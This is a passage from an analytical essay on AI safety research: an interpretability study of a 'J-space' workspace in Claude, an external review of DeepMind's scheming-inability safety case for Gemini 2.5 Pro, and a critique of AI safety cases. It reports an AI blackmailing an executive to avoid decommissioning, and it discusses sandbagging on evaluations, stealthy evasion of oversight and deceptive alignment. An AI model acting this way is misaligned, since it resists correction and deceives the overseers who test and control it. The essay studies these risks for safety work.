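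The evidence that many processes use the same representation is more mixed. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 exchanges produced the predicted answer, rising to 101 at double strength. In most of the failures, the original concept was already weak in the J-space. Exchanges of number words failed especially often, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

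The theory also predicts that routine processing doesn't need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In another experiment, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version of this experiment, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions.

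But the prediction is hard to test without an independent account of what is routine. thezvi points out in *No Space Like J-Space* that the paper defines automatic processing only as processing that does not need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues do suggest this definition, and under it the prediction cannot fail. Some results would still have been hard to guess in advance, such as the finding that removing the directions badly damaged translation and answers to open trivia questions, but not answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Perhaps the J-space matters more for composing an answer than for flexible thought. Researchers could test the prediction by asking psychologists to sort a new set of tasks into routine and flexible before anyone removes the directions.

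### Comparing the theory with the evidence

| Property in the theory | Evidence in language models | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules | None identified | Missing |
| Limited capacity | About 25 directions active at once, but only about six unrelated words from a list | Partial |
| Broadcast to all modules | Later parts of the network respond unusually strongly to J-space directions | Reinterpreted as wide influence |
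| Selection that depends on current contents | Words from a new category displace the old ones within a few words | Partial, with the mechanism unknown |
| Ignition | Blended inputs settle sharply on one meaning | Partial |
| Feedback loops | None within a single pass through the network | Reinterpreted as successive layers and generated text |
| Dedicated neurons | Directions spread over ordinary neurons | Missing |

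The capacity figures depend on how the J-lens identifies concepts. Butlin and colleagues note that it can only find concepts that have a single token. A model may represent "sheepdog" as one concept even if its vocabulary splits the word, so the true workspace, if there is one, could hold more than the J-space does. The figure of 25 could also be too high, because several directions may describe one idea. When a model reads a list of animals, for instance, the J-space soon fills with animal words that the model has not yet read.

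As evidence of broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues report that the next layer amplifies J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. They also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information from one token to later ones) that relay J-space directions best. When they switched these heads off, the rate at which the model could report a concept they had planted in it fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off random heads did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive, but point out that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so one would expect them to be influential. The heads might also relay only parts of the J-space.

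Ignition is the best example of the theory leading to a new experiment. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown ignition and proposed presenting stimuli of graded strength. An experiment added to the paper after that draft blended the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and gradually shifted the blend from one to the other. Activations in the early layers changed gradually with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, where the J-space first carries meaningful content, activations jumped from one country to the other at a threshold.

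The theory predicted this result, but other explanations would too. The jump occurs in the activations as a whole and develops only somewhat faster in the J-space. A network without a workspace might also have to settle on one country to continue the sentence. A better test would include a property that stays outside the J-space, such as the number of characters in a line when the model only has to decide where to break it. The theory predicts that such a property would change gradually. In the brain, ignition also strengthens activity in the areas that first processed the picture, whereas a later layer of a language model cannot affect an earlier one in the same pass.

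### The same thing, a similar structure or an analogy

In Lewis's method of defining theoretical terms, a term names whatever fits the theory's description of it. If a global workspace must fit the full description, language models don't have one, because nobody has found modules in them for it to connect. Lewis also let a term name something that nearly fits, but then someone has to decide which parts of the description matter most. Gurnee and colleagues choose the functional properties, such as availability for report and reasoning, and say they do not claim that language models have the full architecture.

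Someone who thinks brains and language models contain the same thing can reply that a workspace is defined by what it does. Dehaene and Naccache likewise consider the missing neurons largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. This reading makes the riskiest predictions, because tests that detect conscious access in people should then give similar results in AI models. In people, for example, learning to connect two events separated by a short gap seems to require awareness. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space makes it harder for Claude to predict the last word when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent. Holding a concept in mind also impaired Claude's arithmetic, though only moderately.

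A similar structure would share some of the brain workspace's organisation without the modules. Butlin and colleagues call this a "privileged stream", in which common mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the network. If a model has such a stream, a strong concept should keep an unrelated one out, and the same attention heads should relay most contents faithfully. A "privileged set" is a group of representations that happen to be accessible for different reasons. They think the evidence for a privileged set is strong, but they are not yet convinced that there is a stream.

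If "workspace" is only an analogy, it may suggest experiments but makes no predictions itself. In the same *External commentary*, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives an explanation that needs no neuroscience. A model that solves a problem in several steps must store the intermediate results somewhere, and if many parts of the network use them, a consistent format is efficient. This "working memory" would explain most of the experiments with spiders and countries, so they don't favour a global workspace over Nanda's simpler account. The results on capacity, selection and ignition could favour a global workspace, but Nanda is less convinced by the paper's more detailed claims about structure.

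Nanda and two colleagues also tried to replicate the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The experiments on multilingual prompts and spelling mistakes worked, and swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of errors or because Qwen is less capable. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so these results do not show that Qwen used the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy.

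The evidence so far best supports a privileged set with some signs of a stream. "Working memory" would describe this with fewer assumptions than "global workspace", though it also comes from psychology. In people, reportability, limited capacity and broadcast may occur together because of how the brain is built. As with human tests of reasoning, researchers have to check whether the same holds for AI models.

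The word "workspace" also affects what people conclude about consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues claim only a functional likeness to access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, and take no position on subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something consists entirely in its entering the workspace, but they advise caution because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain about subjective experience. The newsletter article *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* calls the J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". It also complains that the field's experiments are hard to control and that this paper is unlikely to go through peer review. The complaint about controls applies to some of the experiments, but the comparison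 between the J-space and the remainder is a good control for the functional claim.

The distinction matters most for safety when a developer reads the J-space and finds nothing suspicious. If the J-space is a workspace that deliberate plans have to pass through, the absence of words such as "trick" is some evidence that the model is not planning to deceive. If it is only a set of accessible representations, the model could have such a plan without it appearing there. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, and warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass it.

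Positive findings depend less on the theory, but they still need controls. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to decommission it. With directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" removed, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Nanda thinks recognising the test probably had some effect, but notes that the intervention may also have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, which could itself have changed what it did next.

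## Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme harmfully

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al.), which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming even if it was misaligned. A developer who cannot rule out deceptive plans by reading a model's internal representations may prefer this kind of argument because it does not depend on the model's goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examined the argument in detail and praised its clarity, but concluded that DeepMind's tests gave only weak support to the claims that matter most for deployment.

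### The argument and its evidence

In the reviewers' account, the safety case has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A misaligned AI model could cause severe harm in this deployment only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

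Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind divided situational awareness into knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts for a purpose, and seeking out new ones.

If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument has the form

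H → (S and A);  not S or not A;  therefore not H.

This argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. To establish the conclusion, DeepMind only needs to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities.

DeepMind argued that harmful scheming requires stealth by comparing AI models with employees. Company oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support the claim that harmful scheming also requires situational awareness, DeepMind cited two papers and described their view as expert consensus.

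The comparison with employees makes this an unusual inability argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls an argument that relies on safeguards a control argument. DeepMind's argument is partly of this kind, because how much stealth a model would need depends on how closely people are watching. If Google relaxed its oversight, a model might become dangerous without gaining any new ability.

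DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with five stealth evaluations and 11 situational-awareness evaluations. The model did poorly on the two stealth tasks that most directly test concealment. The other stealth results were less reassuring. In one test, AI models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent of the time without being detected. On the situational-awareness tasks, the models did not reliably show the behaviour DeepMind was looking for.

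DeepMind listed many weaknesses in its own case. A model might have some other superhuman ability, work too fast for people to follow, or get more opportunities to do harm than an employee does. Developers might oversee AI models less closely than staff, partly to save money. The tests might be too hard or too specific to indicate what a model could do elsewhere. The model might have failed because the testers did not elicit its best performance, or because it was sandbagging. DeepMind also said readers should take the human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt" and called its pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". It nevertheless expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months.

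### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong explained the intended top-level claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The published review does not include a reply from DeepMind.

The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid adopting one another's views. They then split the work of checking the logic, the cited literature and the evaluations. Their final list contains 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already raised. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not justified its conclusion. One concerned the evaluations and another the reliance on human oversight. The third was that tests of a product are not enough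 without evidence about the organisation that makes it.

They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, a common way to counter a developer's bias towards its own conclusion. They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The model card cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was a research exercise, complaints about missing engineering documents are much weaker, but doubts about whether the evidence supports the conclusion still apply, because a research paper can also draw too strong a conclusion.

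Some terms were too vague to check. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

### Assurance theories

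The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method of writing and checking safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, developed with John Rushby. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) describes a case as a tree in which evidence supports claims, which support further claims. Wherever possible, each step should be deductive, so that a claim must be true if everything directly below it is true. Critics then raise objections, called defeaters, and the developer has to answer each one or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

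Evidence enters the tree in two steps. Suppose engineers test a program and record which parts of it ran. The measured claim describes what they found, for example that the tests covered the required share of the program. The useful claim is what the safety case needs, for example that the program contains no unreachable code, which should never run but which a fault might trigger. The engineers need a reason to move from the measured claim to the useful one, and that reason may hold only under certain conditions. In the example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), the engineers must have measured coverage on the executable program, not its source code.

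An assurance theory sets out such reasons and conditions once, for use in many safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby define theories as "self-contained technical descriptions and assurance arguments" for particular assurance methods or parts of systems. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on checking cases by computer, treats theories as reusable templates. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that keeping theories separate also saves work. A reviewer who already accepts a theory of software testing needs to check only that its conditions hold for the new program. Bloomfield and Rushby would like standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines.

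DeepMind's case cites no assurance theories, but the reviewers found several implicit ones. One, which they called "Theory 1", is the premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. It works like a theory because a developer could use it in a case for any model in a similar deployment. DeepMind's whole argument depends on it, so the company needed to support it separately and state the conditions under which it holds.

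Theory 1 does not quite fit Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, because it concerns the abilities that harm requires and not a method of gathering evidence. The definition would better fit an explanation of why failing DeepMind's tasks shows that a model lacks an ability. That explanation would link the measured claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the tasks to the useful claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness to do harm. The reviewers found no adequate explanation of this link either.

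On the syntactic account of theories, Theory 1 resembles a law because it is a universal statement that, together with a statement about Gemini, logically implies the conclusion. It would be refuted by a single possible case in which a scheming model causes severe harm while lacking at least one of the two abilities.

### Whether past accidents refute the premise

The reviewers looked for real cases of severe harm that had not required exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began running faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, the people responsible had privileged access and ordinary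 controls failed.

Only the CrowdStrike case meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion. But one example is enough to refute DeepMind's claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", which it used to support Theory 1. In its diagram, DeepMind promises threat modelling and examples for this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

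If Theory 1 is about scheming, the accidents do not refute it. A scheming model has a purpose to hide, so it might need stealth where an engineer who makes an honest mistake does not. But the CrowdStrike accident shows that ordinary checks can let through a single change with enormous effects. This removes much of the support for the premise that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans, rather than some lesser amount, though the premise could still be true.

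DeepMind could respond by replacing "cannot" with "are very unlikely to", since one disaster among a great many software updates is compatible with the weaker claim. It would then have to estimate how often oversight fails and whether it fails more often for AI models, as several of DeepMind's own caveats suggest it might.

The conclusion in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is also broader than the one in the text because it doesn't mention scheming. The reviewers took this wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The CrowdStrike example is a much more serious problem for this broader claim, since a model could make the same kind of mistake as an engineer.

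The reviewers also objected to Theory 1 on the grounds that a model may not need much situational awareness if its users supply the relevant information. They added that one of the two papers DeepMind cited for the need for situational awareness also discusses failures that don't require any, such as a model learning the wrong goal in training. They therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. The case would then allow for the possibility that either ability alone is enough for severe harm, but DeepMind could no longer rely on whichever set of tests gave the better result.

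### How strongly the failures support inability

The reviewers judged the evaluations using confirmation theory, which measures how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. They asked whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They considered whether the tasks represent the ability in question (proxy validity, a matter of construct validity), whether the model clearly did badly on them (performance) and whether the results carry over to deployment (transfer). Their scale ran from strong, moderate and weak confirmation through mixed or neutral to disconfirmation.

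| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the ability? | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Did the model do badly on them? | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Does it lack the ability in deployment? | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

Only two of the five stealth tasks provided much evidence. In a third, the model had to pursue a strategy over a long period, so it could have failed simply because it planned badly. The reviewers call the remaining two weak evidence about stealth in one appendix, but count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

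The reviewers estimated that the 11 situational-awareness tasks amounted to only about three distinct tests. In nine of the tasks, the model had to notice that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. Most tasks also took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over time through stored memory.

A formula in Barrett, Fox and colleagues' paper explains why near-copies of a test add little. If C is the claim, and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, the second multiplies the probability of the claim by

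P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

A model that has failed one configuration task will probably fail the next, whether or not it lacks situational awareness in general. The probability of the second failure is therefore close to 1 in both cases, and so is the ratio of the two probabilities, which means the second failure adds little evidence. A different kind of test could add much more, because its result would be harder to predict from the first failure.

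The largest gap in the argument is whether the test results would hold in actual use. DeepMind mainly tested the model on its own, but a company would use it with tools, memory and access to internal information, any of which might make up for something the model lacks. The reviewers' verdict of weak confirmation seems right for this reason. The model's failures are still evidence for DeepMind's argument, since a model with excellent stealth should have done better on the two concealment tasks. But they support a claim about the tasks tested much better than a claim about everything the model could do inside Google.

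### What sandbagging does to a failed test

Sandbagging is a particular problem for inability arguments because their evidence is that the model failed tests. The reviewers therefore treat DeepMind's results as lower bounds on the model's ability.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an incapable model fails a certain test 95 per cent of the time and that a capable model doing its best fails 5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a failure if the model is incapable divided by its probability if the model is capable, is

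0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

Suppose also that, before the test, the developer thinks the model is equally likely to be capable or incapable, so the odds of incapability are one to one. Failing the test multiplies those odds by 19, which raises the probability that the model is incapable from 50 to 95 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a capable model would fail on purpose. Its total chance of failing is

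0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335,

so the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.335, or about 2.8. The same failure now raises the probability of incapability only to 74 per cent.

More tests do not solve the problem if a model that sandbags on one would sandbag on all of them. The last column of the table assumes that the model fails five tests and that the tests are otherwise independent.

| Chance that a capable model sandbags | Likelihood ratio of one failure | Probability of incapability after one failure | After five failures |
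|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 5% | 9.7 | 91% | 94% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 74% | 72% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 49% | 44% |

If the chance of sandbagging is 30 per cent, five failures are slightly weaker evidence than one, because an incapable model would occasionally pass by luck and a sandbagging model never would. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.30, or about 3.3, however many tests the developer adds, and the developer can raise that limit only by making sandbagging less likely.

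DeepMind could plausibly reply that a model without situational awareness could not sandbag, because it would not know that it was being tested. But a sandbagging model would also fail the tests for situational awareness, so DeepMind needs other evidence. The reviewers point out that DeepMind did not examine the model's internal states or use techniques for bringing out hidden abilities. They also criticise DeepMind for not proving that the model was not sandbagging, which asks for too much, because evidence short of proof would also strengthen the argument. In the table, reducing the chance of sandbagging from 30 to 5 per cent raises the probability of incapability after one failure from 74 to 91 per cent.

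The final probability can also hide how little a test contributed. If the developer had started out 90 per cent sure that the model was incapable, a failure with a likelihood ratio of 2.8 would have brought it to 96 per cent. That sounds impressive, but most of it was there before the test. Confirmation measures separate the contribution of the evidence from the starting point. For evidence E and claim C, two that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend are

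Keynes: log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it does not depend on how sure the developer was before seeing the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use such measures in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* to check that evidence is weighty enough to accept a claim and build on it.

The reviewers did not report numbers of this kind for DeepMind's evaluations because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped. They also thought the main disputes were about whether the tasks measured the right thing and whether the results would transfer, which no formula for combining results would settle. The two reviewers who did this work found the process valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

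### Stating confidence in the whole case

A decision-maker needs to know how likely the whole argument is to be right, because even a small chance that it is wrong can dominate the risk. If the argument is right with probability P, the overall risk, in a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby give, is

R = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong).

The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a one in ten million chance of a catastrophe per year. Suppose a system meets this limit if its safety case is right, but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per year if the case is wrong. A developer who is 99 per cent confident in the case should then estimate the overall risk at about one in 100,000 per year, which is 100 times the limit.

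The simplest way to calculate confidence is to multiply the probabilities of all the claims the conclusion depends on. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried both on a small part of an invented safety case, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. With their illustrative probabilities, multiplication gave 20 per cent confidence and adding the doubts gave zero confidence. To reach 95 per cent by either method, the company would need to be 99.3 per cent sure of each of seven components, and a complete safety case has many more components than that.

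Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, no longer recommend them for general use. Confidence calculated this way falls as the argument gets longer, even when a developer has added claims to strengthen the argument. In their newer method, the calculation depends on how the claims work together.

- If several steps must all succeed, as in the seven-day example, the assessor multiplies their probabilities.
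- If the claims cover separate hazards, she takes an average, weighted by how much of the risk each hazard accounts for.
- If independent kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, she multiplies the doubts. Testing that gives 95 per cent confidence and a separate analysis that gives 90 per cent leave a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent.

She then multiplies each result by her confidence that the conditions for that step hold. If she is 90 per cent sure that the testing and the analysis are independent and sufficient, the 99.5 per cent falls to 89.5 per cent.

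The arithmetic for independent evidence also applies to DeepMind's premise that Gemini lacks at least one of two abilities, sufficient stealth and situational awareness. Suppose an assessor is 70 per cent sure that it lacks each one. If her two doubts are independent, she can be 91 per cent sure that it lacks at least one. If both doubts come from the possibility that the model sandbagged on all the tests, the second set of tests adds nothing and she should stay at 70 per cent.

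Other methods have different weaknesses. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some of her belief undecided between possibilities, but researchers disagree about how to combine evidence from several sources. A Bayesian network can represent claims that depend on one another, but someone has to work out those dependencies. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, the Baconian probability, which gives the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. If all 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list remain open, DeepMind's case scores 0|20, whether they are serious or trivial.

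Many people who work with safety cases distrust such numbers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. They also cite a critique by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who found that proposed methods can give implausible results. One problem is that an average can hide a weak claim. If 19 equally weighted claims have a probability of 95 per cent and one has a probability of 5 per cent, the average is 90.5 per cent, even if the whole case depends on the weak claim.

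Bloomfield and Rushby answer that an assessor should calculate confidence only after she has judged the argument logically sound and dealt with the defeaters. She would then reject the weak claim before averaging anything. This is a good answer, but it means that confidence figures are unavailable for the many cases that have not reached that stage.

DeepMind's case had not reached it, so the reviewers gave no overall figure. Defeaters were still open, and DeepMind had not specified how much confidence the decision required. Any overall figure would also have required a probability for Theory 1, and the reviewers had found little support for the theory's claims about how much stealth and situational awareness severe harm requires.

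## What an argument must contain to count as a safety case

The reviewers of DeepMind's argument judged it by standards from older industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply similar standards to AI safety cases in general. The three work at the University of York, where much of safety case theory originated. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the basic idea but left out much of what safety engineers do. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but this justification works only if the AI versions keep the parts that made safety cases useful there.

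### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases began in British nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, while *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the 1950s. Regulations in 1992 extended the requirement for a safety case to offshore oil and gas, four years after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

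The theory came later, in the 1990s, when researchers at York and at the consultancy Adelard, including Bloomfield, built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument. Toulmin held that anyone who moves from data to a claim should be able to state a general reason for the step, which he called a warrant. The York group also developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of diagram that breaks a goal into smaller goals and then into evidence. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. *Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2023) reports that Norway, Australia and New Zealand also require safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants and public transport, and that suppliers of health software to the National Health Service in England have had to submit them since 2013.

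To write a safety case, engineers first describe the system and where and how people will use it. They look for hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and enter them in a hazard log that records who must deal with each one. If they can't remove a hazard, they try to make the harm less likely or less severe. Some risk usually remains, and a named risk owner has to decide whether to accept it. Engineers start this work when development begins and keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service.

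In Britain, the usual criterion for accepting a risk is that it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 10 people, and a new valve would halve that chance. If C is the cost of the valve, N the number of deaths in an accident and Δp the reduction in its probability, then

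cost per death prevented = C / (N × Δp).

Here N × Δp is 0.005. A valve that costs £10,000 therefore prevents deaths at £2 million each, and the operator should probably fit it. If the valve cost £10 million, the figure would be £2 billion per death prevented, and the operator could reasonably refuse.

### The AI versions of 2024

Two papers from 2024 shaped most later work on safety cases for AI. In one, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues distinguish four types of argument.

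- Inability, as in M's case: the AI system could not cause a catastrophe.
- Control: the safeguards around the system would prevent a catastrophe.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- Deference: AI advisers with a good record judge the system to be safe, at a stage when people can no longer judge for themselves.

They define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Each of their safety cases covers a limited period of deployment.

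In the other paper, Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with fixed rules as a way of regulating AI. Rules could soon be out of date, and developers know more about their systems than regulators do, so it may be better to let developers choose their own methods and require them to justify the result. But a regulator then needs experts to review each case, may judge similar cases differently, and may rely too much on what the industry tells it. Outsiders may also never see the safety case.

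### What is lost, according to the York group

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases begin too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at its propellers provide only part of the evidence. In AI, a developer typically finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. By Feakins and colleagues' standard, the case for model M, with its 40 failed break-ins, is only a fragment of a safety case. It leaves out how the developer settled on cyberattacks as the hazard, what it did during training to limit them, and who will check the argument when M changes.

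They also think AI researchers look for too few hazards. Learning the wrong goal is a hazard in any AI model, but a developer that considers only catastrophes might ignore it until the possible damage reached billions of dollars. Ordinary hazard analysis lists the source of harm separately from its severity, so the developer would note the problem at once. It might also notice smaller harms, such as those from a model that flatters its users.

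Some AI safety cases also lack Toulmin's warrant, the argument that connects evidence to a claim. One published template offers evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but no argument for why the evidence supports that claim. Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, since regulators adopted safety cases partly to move away from such standards.

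They conclude that the success of safety cases in the older industries is no reason to use them for AI if no techniques carry over. This is logically correct. Their complaint about timing, however, applies more to what AI researchers emphasise than to how those researchers define a safety case. Buhl and colleagues accept that a safety case could inform the decision to start training, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context.

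### The rebuilt case

Feakins and colleagues then sketch a safety case of their own in GSN, which works as follows.

1. The top goal is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact in a stated context, for example when the public can use it online. The developer has to define each of these terms.
2. The developer lists the hazardous events that could lead to such an impact, and gives reasons for thinking the list complete. The sketch covers two of them, deceptive alignment and output that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
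3. For each event, the developer argues that the risk is "sufficiently controlled".
4. It divides the controls into those applied during development, at deployment and afterwards.
5. It supports each control with data.

For CBRN output, the first control is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. The evidence would be fewer harmful outputs than earlier models produced. Filtering can't remove everything, so the developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, gives it written rules, checks users' identities and monitors outputs after release. Training a model on human ratings can make it flatter users more, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept this side effect.

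Deceptive alignment means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developers want during training while having a different goal. Feakins and colleagues let the developer choose between two published definitions. The controls include training the model so that its written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, examining its activations for signs that it recognises tests, and monitoring it after release. They also cite a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that a developer might accept what remains as residual risk. But the rate of bad behaviour in tests doesn't measure the probability of harm, and some of the fall may be due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

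Every result in the sketch is a placeholder, such as "X%", so it shows the form of a safety case but not that any system is safe. To show that, the developer would need real numbers and would also have to know whether the controls fail on the same requests. If refusal training, written rules and monitoring each stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests and fail independently, 1 in 1,000 gets through. But 1 in 10 gets through if every disguise that defeats one control also defeats the other two.

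| Element | Established industries | AI papers of 2024 | York sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description | Design and setting | Training, safeguards and access | Blanks for the developer to fill in |
| Hazards | Systematic search and a log | Mostly capabilities that could cause a catastrophe | Two examples from a longer list |
| Acceptable risk | In Britain, as low as reasonably practicable | A limit on the chance of catastrophe in Buhl and colleagues' sketch | "Sufficiently controlled", with no figure |
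| Upkeep | From development to retirement | Mainly the decision to deploy | Controls at every stage |

The York sketch is weaker than Buhl and colleagues' on acceptable risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity of the harm infinite, and they say that ALARP eases this problem. But ALARP can't do that without a limit on the probability or a finite value for the loss. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no safeguard is ever disproportionately expensive and the developer can never stop adding more.

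### Why AI may need a different kind of case

AI researchers can reply that the older method depends on knowledge they don't have. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers traditionally build a system to a precise specification and check that the system meets it. Nobody writes a full specification for a language model. Developers train it on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not be told when the model changes.

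The worst harms from AI have also never happened. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but that AI lacks the accident records and well-defined failure modes that would make such a target meaningful. Aviation engineers cannot demonstrate that rate by testing alone, because doing so with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. They calculate it from the aircraft's design and the known failure rates of its parts, but an AI model has no comparable parts.

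This weakens the comparison with aircraft. An engineer who adds a second hydraulic system knows why it makes a crash less likely. A developer who filters training data has a plausible reason to expect less dangerous output, but in the York sketch the developer confirms this by testing the finished model, so evidence from development depends partly on the same evaluations as evidence from deployment. Evidence from development is still worth having, because users can't easily extract knowledge that a model never acquired, but they may find a way around its training to refuse.

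AI researchers can also use safety cases that nobody could yet complete, because a sketch of one shows which claims still lack evidence. AISI planned such sketches for models more advanced than any that existed. The York sketch can serve the same purpose, since each "X%" marks a measurement that is still needed. But calling such a sketch a safety case would mislead people deciding whether to release a system. For that decision, I think the York group is right to require a search for hazards, a stated level of acceptable risk and a plan for upkeep, as well as an argument and evidence.

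### Discovery and comparison

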